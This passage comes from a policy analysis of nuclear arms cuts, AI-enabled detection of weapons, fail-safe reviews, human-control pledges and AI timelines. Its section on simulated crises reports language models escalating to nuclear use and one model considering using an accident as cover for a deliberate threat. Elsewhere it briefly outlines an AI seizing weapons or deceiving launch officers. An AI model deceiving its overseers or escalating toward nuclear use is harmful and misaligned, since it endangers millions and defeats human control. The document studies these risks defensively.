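| 250 | 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The harm grows much more slowly than the number of weapons, because the first few hundred hit the places with the most people and the most to burn. An 89 percent cut, from 4,400 weapons to 500, reduces the famine by only about half, though the comparison is rough because the largest war burns different cities. On these figures, cutting deployed warheads from 1,550 to 1,000 would do little to prevent famine after an all-out war, while cutting them to about 100 would help a great deal.

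The famine figures assume that international food trade stops and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, so governments could make a famine less severe by preparing for it.

Scientists disagree more about the soot itself. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner simulated a fire after a small nuclear explosion and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. They concluded that a war with 100 such weapons was unlikely to cool the planet much. Longtime nuclear winter researchers Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the simulation used a suburb with too little to burn. In 2020, a Lawrence Livermore team ran simulations with different amounts of fuel. The smoke soon disappeared when there was little fuel, but with a lot of fuel it rose high enough to cool the climate, though for fewer years than the earlier studies had found.

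The answer depends on how much of a modern city would burn and how fast, which nobody has been able to test. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the field for Congress in 2025 and found large uncertainties at each stage, from the fires to the food supply. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

The amount of soot depends as much on the targets as on the number of warheads. A warhead that hits a silo in a wheat field produces a lot of fallout but not much soot. Planners who had to give up warheads would probably drop silos from their target lists first and keep the cities, so a cut might reduce soot by a smaller proportion than it reduces warheads. Even if the sceptics are right about the climate, deep cuts would in a war save tens or hundreds of millions of people from the explosions themselves.

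### How many would survive a first strike?

A simple formula shows what a state has left after an attack:

Survivors = N × (1 − d × k)

N is the number of warheads, d is the chance that the attacker finds a given warhead, and k is the chance that it destroys a warhead it has found. Suppose k is 1, so the attacker destroys every warhead it finds.

| Chance of being found (d) | Survivors from 300 | Survivors from 1,000 | Force needed for ten survivors |
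|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 500 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |

According to the Arms Control Association, Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that "you only need about ten" nuclear weapons. Even if ten were enough to deter an attack, the number a state has to own to be left with ten rises fiftyfold as detection improves (last column).

When detection is good, a state can keep more warheads from being destroyed by hiding them better than by building more. At d = 0.99, a state with 300 warheads could expand its force to 1,000, and 10 would survive. If it kept the 300 and bought decoys and netting that lowered d to 0.96, 12 would survive.

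More warheads also survive if the attacker's weapons are inaccurate, so near-perfect detection is useful only to an attacker whose weapons are also nearly perfect. At d = 0.99, the 300-warhead force has 33 survivors if k is 0.9, compared with three if k is 1.

### When one breakthrough finds everything

These averages can be badly misleading, because an attacker who finds one weapon tends to find others of the same kind. With 1,000 warheads at sea and d = 0.9, an average of 100 survive in every row of this table.

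| How the attacker finds them | Average survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each warhead separately | 100 | Almost zero |
| Ten submarines with 100 warheads each, found separately | 100 | 35% |
| One breakthrough that exposes every submarine or none | 100 | 90% |

The formula seems to describe the first row, but no real force is arranged that way, because warheads are carried in groups. Britain normally has one submarine on patrol, so an enemy would find either all the warheads at sea or none of them.

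States usually guard against a breakthrough in finding one kind of launcher by owning several kinds. If breakthroughs against submarines and missile trucks are independent and each has a 30 percent chance, the chance of both is only 9 percent. AI weakens this protection because the same lead in software and computing could produce both breakthroughs. The risks would still be partly independent, since finding a submarine and finding a truck involve largely different physics, but a planner should not multiply the probabilities as if they were fully independent.

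In the last row, an attacker also faces a one-in-ten chance of retaliation with 1,000 warheads, which should frighten any attacker. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether it would face that retaliation. A navy that has secretly followed every enemy submarine for six months knows that its tracking method works, while the enemy still thinks its submarines are hidden.

### Smaller but harder to disarm

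Cuts therefore create a dilemma. An arsenal of 100 or 200 warheads would limit the catastrophe if deterrence failed, but if AI raised d to 0.99, a first strike could leave only one or two of them. An arsenal of several thousand is safer from a first strike, but using it could starve much of the world.

The dilemma is less severe if both sides cut, since the attacker then has fewer warheads too. Suppose two states each have 300 silos with one warhead apiece. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 600, and the attacker has only 300. Mutual cuts do less to protect submarines, because an attacker that finds them can sink them with conventional torpedoes.

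If a state puts its 300 warheads in 30 silos, ten to a missile, an attacker can destroy them all with 60 warheads, two per silo. This gives the attacker a strong reason to strike first and the owner a strong reason to launch early. Most proposals would therefore begin with silo missiles that carry several warheads. The United States and Russia agreed to ban these missiles in the 1993 START II treaty, but it never took effect. Russia abandoned it in 2002, a day after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences.

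The United States and Russia could now put more warheads on each missile. All 400 US silo missiles carry a single warhead, but about half could carry three. That would make each of those silos a more valuable target without making it harder to destroy. Russia's new Sarmat missile, which is years behind schedule, can carry ten or more warheads.

The case for removing the silos themselves is less clear, even setting aside the legal minimum of 400 US missiles. An attacker would have to use about 800 warheads against them, and without them a breakthrough against submarines would leave the United States with very little to retaliate with. This is a good reason to keep many silos, but it gives little support for putting more warheads in them. A state that wants a smaller but survivable arsenal should cut the warheads on each launcher before it cuts launchers.

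Warheads removed from a missile can be put back, so rivals will count the empty places as potential warheads. A treaty could require replacing the part that holds the warheads with one that has room for fewer. Reversing that would take much longer than bolting on spare warheads.

The same reasoning applies at sea. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe said in a statement to the Senate that the Navy plans to replace 14 submarines that have 20 working tubes each with at least 12 that have 16. With 12, the total would fall from 280 tubes to 192. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang 2026) reports that the Navy may buy three more submarines. Fifteen lightly loaded submarines would be harder to disarm than 12 full ones carrying the same number of warheads.

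A cheaper step is to keep more of the existing submarines at sea. Suppose a state has six submarines with 50 warheads each, and two are on patrol. A surprise attack destroys the 200 warheads in port, whatever the value of d at sea. If four are on patrol, twice as many warheads have a chance of surviving, and the state has not built anything. But the extra patrols wear out ships and crews. Some recent British patrols have lasted more than six months because other submarines were under repair. Extra patrols also don't protect against a breakthrough that exposes every submarine at once.

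### Limits on defences and sensors

Missile defence is a bigger threat to a small force than to a large one. The present US system can engage about eleven warheads, which is about a tenth of 100 surviving warheads, a third of 30, and all of three. A state that expects its rival's defences to grow will therefore resist cuts even if its missiles are well hidden. US defences are due to grow a lot. According to Liang, the Trump administration asked for $85.8 billion for missile defence in fiscal year 2027, over 25 percent more than a year earlier.

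The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States could offer to limit the most ambitious parts of Golden Dome in return for Chinese concessions. Interceptors in orbit would be the natural first limit, because rivals could see whether the United States was launching them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a limit in 1972. But Golden Dome is one of Trump's favourite projects, and interceptors meant for North Korea's missiles would also stop a few of China's.

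Limits on surveillance would address d directly. Rivals could agree not to follow each other's missile submarines, or to keep their hunting submarines and underwater drones out of agreed patrol areas. Such rules would be hard to enforce because good trackers are hard to detect. Limits on radar satellites look even less promising because armies, farmers and insurers all use the satellites, and AI can extract more information from existing images.

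Arms control also needs some of the same sensors. Because inspectors are unwelcome, the Federation of American Scientists favours "cooperative technical means", in which states help each other's satellites count launchers and bombers. Verifying a treaty takes only an occasional count, while an attacker needs the current location of every mobile launcher. The 1991 START treaty used this difference by having each side, on request, display some of its mobile launchers in the open for satellites to photograph, after which they could drive away and hide. This still works if the launchers can hide again afterwards, but if AI lets a rival track them back to their hiding places, each display would help the rival target them.

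### The case for a larger force

Supporters of damage limitation oppose cuts because counterforce attacks take a lot of warheads. They add that the United States now faces two rivals. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, welcomes the end of the treaty's limits, partly because Russia had stopped implementing them and partly because China may soon join Russia as a nuclear peer.

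The US force already covers fixed targets. Two warheads for each of China's roughly 320 new silos makes about 640. Adding the 300 that Montoya and Kemp allotted to Russia's silos and bases brings the total to about 940, well under the old treaty limit. More warheads would give the United States a larger reserve after a war with one rival, so that it could still threaten the other. But China can offset this benefit by building more silos, even if it leaves them empty, because US planners would need another 200 warheads to cover every 100 silos.

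A more basic problem is that extra warheads raise k, the chance of destroying what the attacker has found, but don't change d. Suppose an enemy has 300 warheads, and a buildup raises k from 0.80 to 0.95. If d is 0.5, the number of surviving warheads falls from 180 to about 158, which would save very few lives. If d is 0.99, the number of survivors falls from about 62 to 18.

Large arsenals and good detection are therefore most useful together. A US buildup offers little protection while rivals' submarines and trucks stay hidden, but it could spare dozens of cities if AI exposes them, and pressure for a buildup will grow if that happens. Rivals can make the same calculation, so they have reason to see extra US warheads and US progress in AI as parts of one plan.

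The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have long taken counterforce seriously, but they do not think it alone should determine the size of the arsenal. According to Asia Times, they argue that a pure counterforce doctrine requires more weapons without improving deterrence. They would keep counterforce options for limited wars and threaten cities and industry in extreme ones, which requires far fewer warheads. However, attacking cities and industry would produce the most soot per warhead, a drawback of every small deterrent.

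The case for a bigger US force is weak for now. The added warheads would be meant to destroy weapons that the United States mostly cannot find, and becoming able to destroy them would encourage Russia and China to build more.

### Why three is harder than two

Washington and Moscow could agree on equal limits because their forces were about equal, but China has a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States. Equal limits at the old US-Russian level would allow China to more than double its arsenal, while limits at China's level would require the two larger powers to give up more than four fifths of theirs. Cutting all three arsenals by the same percentage would leave China permanently behind. A Chinese spokesman said in February that China's force was not on the same level as the other two, so it would not join disarmament talks for the time being.

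Trump says the Chinese ask about a cut of 2,000 weapons. Even that would leave the United States with 1,700, nearly three times as many as China has now. Trading the cut for a real halt to China's buildup would not be reckless, as long as the 2,000 came mostly out of storage. But Congress would be very hard to persuade, and Trump called the cut "a hard thing" to do.

Parity is difficult to achieve among three countries. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on matching the United States, both can be satisfied only if China has no weapons. Otherwise the United States or Russia, or both, must accept being outnumbered and trust that the weapons left after a first strike would be enough to retaliate.

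The United States, Russia and China also disagree about what to count. New START's limit on deployed warheads would barely affect China, which has deployed about 34. Limiting stored warheads would require inspectors to enter bunkers, which no treaty has achieved. Launchers are a more promising unit because satellites can see them, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. But a launcher count would penalise China for empty silos that may be there to absorb American warheads in an attack. Russia also wants British and French weapons included, while the United States wants to limit Russia's roughly 1,800 short-range warheads.

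Politics outside the nuclear field hinders reductions too. Russia will no longer discuss arms control separately from its wider relations with the United States, and China likewise refuses to discuss it separately from Taiwan. The Trump administration has also cut the budgets of the offices that would negotiate and verify a treaty.

American restraint may not slow China's nuclear buildup. If China is expanding its arsenal because it fears a disarming strike, as Hui Zhang argues, then limits on US counterforce and missile defence should help. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gives a more political explanation, that Chinese leaders believe looking weak invites American pressure. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports Zhao's view that the broader aim is to undermine US confidence in American dominance. A government with that aim would want a large arsenal even if its missiles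 were completely safe from attack.

A treaty would also be slow. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in September that even two-way talks would take so long that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). New START took about a year to negotiate and then gave the two sides seven years to reach its limits. A more realistic first step would be for the United States and Russia to declare that they will stay at about 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and for China to declare a pause in building silos. Satellites could verify the silo pause better than the warhead limits.

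### What cuts are worth on each course

If AI progress is slow, cuts are a good idea. The Obama administration concluded in 2013 that the United States could reduce its deployed warheads by up to a third and still deter attack, and this would remain true because submarines would stay hidden. If the United States and Russia each cut to about 1,000 deployed warheads, they would save money and ease some of the pressure on China to build more. Cuts of this size would do little to limit the famine that could follow a nuclear war, because that would require far fewer warheads.

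If AI is powerful but not decisive, deep cuts become risky, especially for China and Russia. The best policy is probably to hold total numbers where they are, spread warheads over more launchers, and negotiate about missile defences and submarine tracking before making cuts. A US buildup would be a mistake, because rivals already worried about detection would read it as preparation for a first strike. Small nuclear powers such as Britain and France have little left to cut and should spend their money on hiding their weapons.

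If AI gives one state a decisive lead, a rival that has made deep cuts will be easier to disarm. Keeping a larger force would mainly delay this, since the leader would have to build more interceptors and weapons before it dared to attack. At d = 0.99, only ten of 1,000 warheads would survive a first strike, and good missile defences could stop those. The leading state could safely cut its own warheads, but this would reassure its rivals only slightly more than a pledge would.

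The argument changes if the danger is an AI system that seizes control of existing weapons. A survivable force would not deter such a system, because the threat comes from inside the force, and every extra warhead is one more that the system might use. The roughly 2,100 warheads on high alert matter most. Those in storage are much safer, since people would have to fetch and mount them. A seizure looks unlikely while launching a missile takes several people in separate places, although a system that could deceive those people would not need to control the missiles directly. Modest cuts would do little to limit the harm from a seizure. If Xia and her colleagues are right, 500 warheads used on cities would be enough to starve billions of people, so only a reduction to very low numbers would change the outcome much. A state worried about its human rivals will be least willing to make cuts that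 deep.

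## Fail-safe reviews and pledges of human control

Fail-safe reviews and pledges of human control were the two measures that analysts promoted most in 2025 and 2026. Both require much less than deep cuts in warheads, which take years of work and need willing rivals. In a fail-safe review, a state inspects its own nuclear weapons, sensors and command system for ways that someone could use a weapon by mistake or without authority. In a pledge of human control, a government promises that a person will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither measure removes a warhead or takes a missile off alert, which makes both easy for governments to accept but is also a reason to doubt how much they achieve.

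### How a fail-safe review works

Fail-safe reviewers start with a disaster, such as a submarine crew firing its missiles without an order, and work backwards. They ask how many officers would have to cooperate, what lock would stop them, who holds the code, and whether a forged order would fool the crew. They then test each route to a launch, and the government pays to close the ones that work.

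In 1990 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, set up a fail-safe review under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Its best-known result concerned submarines, whose crews could physically launch without a code from shore. By 1997 the Navy had locked a key needed for launch in a safe on each submarine, and a crew now gets the combination only with a valid launch order. Congress ordered another independent review in December 2021, covering the weapons, their command system and the sensors that warn of attack. The government has said little publicly about that review's findings.

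Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) calls for a new generation of reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Williams thinks AI may undermine earlier reviewers' assumptions, including that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A lock is fairly easy to test because it should refuse every wrong code, but a language model can answer a question correctly a thousand times and then fail when someone words it differently.

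Williams also wants reviewers to look beyond the command system, because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations. Even if the launch codes were secure, a president could act on false information produced by software outside that system.

The two US reviews were three decades apart, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Reviewers would need a permanent staff and the power to block an update.

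They would also need priorities. A paper by Austin Long, now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the risks of different uses of AI.

| Task | What AI might do | Long's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Predict which parts will fail | Modest or negligible |
| Planning | Sort satellite images, plan bomber routes | Fairly low |
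| Warning | Combine sensor reports with intelligence on the enemy | Probably modest, since the present system is already partly automatic |
| Advising the president | Look up facts, or recommend a response | Grows as the software moves from reference book to adviser |
| Carrying out an order | Reroute messages around broken links | Low |
| Carrying out an order | Reassign missiles to new targets during a war | High |

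Long may underestimate the risks of warning software. Software that counts an enemy's readiness as evidence of attack will be more likely to treat a faulty sensor reading as real during a crisis.

A tool's use can also shift from one row to another. A program that predicts which parts will fail also shows which missiles are most reliable, so planners may start using it to choose which to fire first. The federation recommends new tests and approval before any such change in use. Reviewers should also list the computers that nuclear and conventional forces share. The Arms Control Association warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate the two command systems, so an enemy who hacked a conventional network might appear to be attacking the nuclear one.

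A government can start a review without asking a rival, as the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* points out. The group, made up largely of former officials and experts, urged the five recognised nuclear powers to endorse such reviews jointly at the 2026 NPT conference. Rivals benefit too, since the United States is safer if Russia finds a fault in its own warning system. But rivals cannot tell a serious review from a token one, and a government that finds a flaw that is expensive to fix can quietly leave it unfixed.

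### The Biden-Xi statement

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reports that a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly invited China and Russia to match it.

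Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now promised human control in some form, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Russia's version is looser than the Lima wording. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2026 Russian report in which human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role". Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it easy to disavow launches by AI but have not made formal commitments.

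The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps that lead up to it. Software could merge the sensor reports into a single warning, rank three responses and give the president four minutes to choose. If the president picked the top one, the United States would have kept its word because a person decided, even though the software had produced the warning and ranked the responses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of commanders under pressure receiving this kind of list.

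It is also unclear when the person has to decide. A leader could order a machine in peacetime to retaliate if an attack kills the government, and then claim that a human made the decision months earlier.

"Human in the loop", the usual phrase for this principle, once required more of people. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, they were expected to check the information from the command system and deal with its faults as well as decide on a launch. The United States, China and Russia have not agreed on what meaningful human control requires in practice, according to an article for the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon body.

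Excluding AI from all the work that precedes a decision on nuclear use could make that decision worse. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only a few minutes to decide cannot properly weigh the alternatives today, and that software might help by estimating each one's military effects and civilian deaths. This is plausible if the software is reliable, but a president could not check its reliability in those few minutes.

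Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These could include showing officers the raw sensor readings beside any AI assessment and recording what the software recommended. The treaty that the Rome Declaration proposes would need this sort of detail. According to Perry World House, some AI testing standards are already public because AI began as a commercial technology, so governments could refer to them without revealing secrets.

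Governments can also commit to human control through national law. Guerra (2024) argued in *Modernizing Arms Control* that human oversight of nuclear command should be a legal requirement, which Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had already proposed in a bill. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop but, like the Lima statement, does not define control.

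### A ceiling on accidental launch

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that states agree on a maximum chance of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could then meet the limit in its own way, with or without AI.

The idea comes from nuclear power. US regulators used to prescribe the safety equipment a reactor must have. By 1986 they had also set a goal for the result, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. They illustrate such rules with the example of a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device.

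To estimate the chance of a launch, analysts would draw an event tree, which follows an initial error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose that once in ten years an AI system reports an attack that is not happening. Other systems fail to correct the error one time in 100, officers miss it one time in 100, and the leader then launches one time in ten. With these invented figures, the yearly chance is

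0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million, ten times the proposed ceiling. The state would have to improve a safeguard or remove the AI. If officers came to trust the software so much that they missed half of its errors, the chance would rise to 1 in 20,000. The Lima statement treats both cases alike, since a person decides in each, and a ceiling would tell them apart.

Nobody could confirm that a state had met the ceiling. The 51 years without a mistaken launch only rule out a risk above about 6 percent a year, and ruling out one above 1 in 10 million in the same way would take about 30 million years. The median estimate from Barrett and his colleagues' fault tree, 0.9 percent a year, is 90,000 times the ceiling, so a state's compliance would depend almost entirely on whose model it used. The record of nuclear power is also a reason for caution, because Chernobyl and Fukushima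 both released large amounts of radioactive material within the roughly 20,000 reactor-years that the world's reactors have run, although neither plant was subject to the US goal.

Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying to calculate it would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. The event tree is probably more useful than the risk ceiling, since it lets a government compare two designs even when the absolute risk estimates are poor. Rivals are unlikely to exchange their event trees, because the trees would show hackers where to attack.

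### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

If leaders take advice from AI, the kind of advice it gives matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

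On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice was informed.

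At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how often each model used them or escalated further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from a small sample. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 in tactical use is three sides. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents in which the simulation escalated a lesser nuclear move. Gemini chose all-out war once.

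Deadlines mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of each scenario, but the result is worrying because leaders facing a nuclear attack always have a deadline. A reviewer who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it cautious.

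None of the models in these games ever made a concession, even when losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. In some games, Claude considered using its own accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. This is a good reason to be wary of any hotline message an AI system helps write.

Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test with far less alarming results. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

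In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, and Claude never did.

The answers were unstable, however. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser that might recommend either a nuclear threat or diplomacy in the same situation is dangerous, even if its advice is moderate on average. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent) than when advising the United States (10 percent), though some of that difference may reflect the countries'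 real policies.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne counts games, which averaged about 16 turns, with two players each making a choice every turn. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 48 percent of such games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne's models were competing to win and could see their position getting worse.

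Neither study can predict what a president would do. The models did not face the loss of real cities or the pressure of frightened colleagues, and much of the text on nuclear strategy in their training data comes from Cold War writers who discussed limited nuclear use as a practical option. Jensen and colleagues did not test their scenarios on human experts, so nobody knows whether 23 percent is high by human standards. Payne cites an earlier US-China war game in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. Leaders have avoided nuclear use since 1945, but they have faced too few severe crises to show how they would act in the next one.

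The games are better evidence about the software. They show that a model's advice can change when a deadline is added, when a country's name is changed, or even when nothing in the scenario changes. Military systems will have different instructions and data, so reviewers would have to test each one in the form that officers will use, under time limits.

### Does anyone want to automate a launch?

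AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that these fears distract from likelier dangers. Political leaders, especially dictators, are reluctant to give up their most important decisions. In China, Xi holds the authority to launch as chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for making nuclear decisions. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither wanted what they gave up, and governments should worry more about arms races, deception and weapons that shorten warning times.

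This argument is convincing for the United States and China today, but less so for a leader who fears dying in a first strike and trusts nobody to retaliate afterwards. Long points out that Soviet leaders had no clear successors and distrusted their generals, so they built the semi-automatic Perimeter system. A future dictator in that position might want a program trained to decide as he would.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective. Payne describes their earlier experiments as evidence that automated threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. North Korea, whose law provides for automatic retaliation, has made no pledge of human control.

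The pledge therefore has the least effect where automation is most tempting. It is still worth making, because it requires no sacrifice and gives officers an argument against anyone who later proposes an automatic system. But governments may treat it as sufficient. Long calls agreements of this kind "the lowest-hanging fruit" and expects verification and transparency to be harder.

### Reviews and pledges as AI advances

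Ordinary faults justify a fail-safe review even under slow AI progress. A good review in the 1970s might have revealed that one bad chip could make NORAD's screens show a false missile attack. Reviews cost little compared with the weapons, and they are safer than de-alerting or deep cuts because they leave a state's ability to retaliate intact. But their recommendations can take years to carry out. The Navy finished fitting its submarine safes about five years after Kirkpatrick's committee reported. A pledge of human control would change little if AI progress were slow, because armed forces would have little AI to restrain.

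Fail-safe reviews are most valuable if AI is powerful but not decisive. Hackers would keep finding new weaknesses, and commanders would want faster software to keep up with their rivals. A state would need to inspect its systems continually, using AI to search for flaws. The pledge of human control would also matter more, provided governments had agreed on safeguards before their officers came to depend on the software. A review would still be more worthwhile than the pledge, because it helps even if every rival is lying about keeping humans in control.

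With decisive AI, a fail-safe review could help a weaker state keep its command system working, but it could not hide the state's submarines or stop interceptors from shooting down its missiles. The state's leaders would also have their strongest reason yet to automate retaliation, and a pledge of human control would probably not stop them. Trusted officers in a protected bunker, or a delayed order like Winnefeld's, would let them retaliate without leaving the decision to a machine.

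The leading state would have a different reason to inspect its own forces, because its AI would be the most capable in the world and might be in use throughout its armed forces. Reviewers would have to ask whether a single system could deceive every person whose cooperation a launch requires, and make sure that some of those people got their information independently of it.

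## How AI timelines change the value of each measure

After the 1990 fail-safe review, the US Navy took until 1997 to fit the resulting safes on its submarines. The delay hardly mattered, because the safes could then prevent unauthorised launches for decades. A similar delay would matter much more now if AI transforms the balance of power within a few years. Some researchers who study global catastrophes go further and argue that short AI timelines, meaning forecasts that very capable AI will arrive soon, make all nuclear risk reduction less valuable.

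### The argument from short timelines

If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year and AI transforms the balance of power in 50 years, there is about a 22 percent chance that a nuclear war comes first. That chance falls to 7 percent if the transformation takes 15 years, and to 1.5 percent if it takes three. A measure that removes a fifth of the risk therefore removes much less over three years than over 50, and a slow measure may not take effect in time to remove any. On this view, people who could work on either nuclear risk or AI should usually choose AI.

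The argument makes four assumptions:

1. AI will soon change the world so much that today's nuclear measures stop mattering, for example because one state has disarmed the others.
2. The yearly risk of nuclear war will stay about the same until then.
3. A nuclear war before the change would not affect how the change goes.
4. Nothing that a measure achieves will last beyond the change.

Today's nuclear risk reduction measures could remain useful even if AI soon outperforms human experts. If AI is powerful but not decisive, states will still have nuclear weapons, false alarms and crises. The measures clearly become irrelevant only if AI is decisive or if an AI system takes power from every government.

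The risk of nuclear war may also rise as the change approaches. Generous and colleagues suggest that an AI lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage, and that fear of such a gap could lead states to strike each other's AI infrastructure. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI can already speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. If they are right, the last few years before the change could account for much of the total risk.

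A nuclear war could also wreck cooperation on AI. The United States and China would probably not agree to limit AI soon after destroying each other's cities. The harm to cooperation is uncertain, though, because governments founded both the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars, and there is little cooperation on AI to lose. A war might even slow AI progress by destroying chip factories.

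Peacetime diplomacy is a more dependable link between nuclear risk reduction and AI. Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. US and Chinese officials who negotiated nuclear safeguards would gain practice at negotiating about AI, and that practice becomes more valuable as AI timelines shorten.

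Some measures may also outlast the changes AI brings. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has outlasted the Soviet Union, and Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade survived the Industrial Revolution. Few people could have predicted which laws and institutions would last, so the chance that a measure will last is a reason to value it somewhat more, but not to build a plan on it.

The short-timelines argument is strongest against slow measures that only lower the risk later on, and much weaker against quick measures that would help during a tense few years.

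### A model of timing

A simple formula shows how much timing matters:

Risk averted ≈ r × c × (T − L)

Here r is the yearly risk of nuclear war, c is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is its lead time in years, and T is the number of years until the measure stops mattering. If L is greater than T, the measure does not reduce the risk. The table uses illustrative values of 0.5 percent for r and 20 percent for c. The results are in percentage points, so 0.2 means one chance in 500 of preventing a war.

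| Lead time | T = 3 years | T = 7 years | T = 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If r doubles, every number in the table doubles and the ranking of the measures stays the same. The size of r therefore matters for deciding whether to work on nuclear risk at all, but is little help to a government choosing between measures.

The ranking of the measures can depend on T. Suppose a hotline takes a year to set up and then removes 10 percent of the risk, while a treaty takes eight years and then removes 30 percent. The treaty averts more risk than the hotline only if T is longer than 11.5 years.

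Nobody knows T, and using its average would be a mistake. If T is equally likely to be three or 15 years, the average is nine, and a measure with a five-year lead time would appear to work for four years. It would actually work for either zero or ten years, an average of five. Using the average T therefore slightly undervalues slow measures. Nearly all of their value comes from the chance that T is long.

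A dangerous final year weakens the short-timelines argument considerably. Suppose r is 0.5 percent in every year except the last one before the change, when it is 3 percent. The measure with a one-year lead time now averts 0.7 percentage points if T is three and 1.9 if T is 15. It therefore loses less than two thirds of its value when the timeline shortens, compared with six sevenths when the risk was constant. The measure with a five-year lead time still averts nothing if T is three, however dangerous the final year is.

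The formula also leaves out the harm a measure might do if circumstances change. Deep cuts or de-alerting could make a state easier to disarm once a rival can find its weapons. For measures of this kind, the time needed to reverse them can matter more than the lead time. Suppose such a measure adds 0.5 percentage points of risk a year from the time the rival can find the weapons until the government reverses it. The extra risk is about 0.01 points if reversal takes a week and 2 points if it takes four years. Those 2 points are twice what a measure with a five-year lead time averts when T is 15.

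### What forecasters expect

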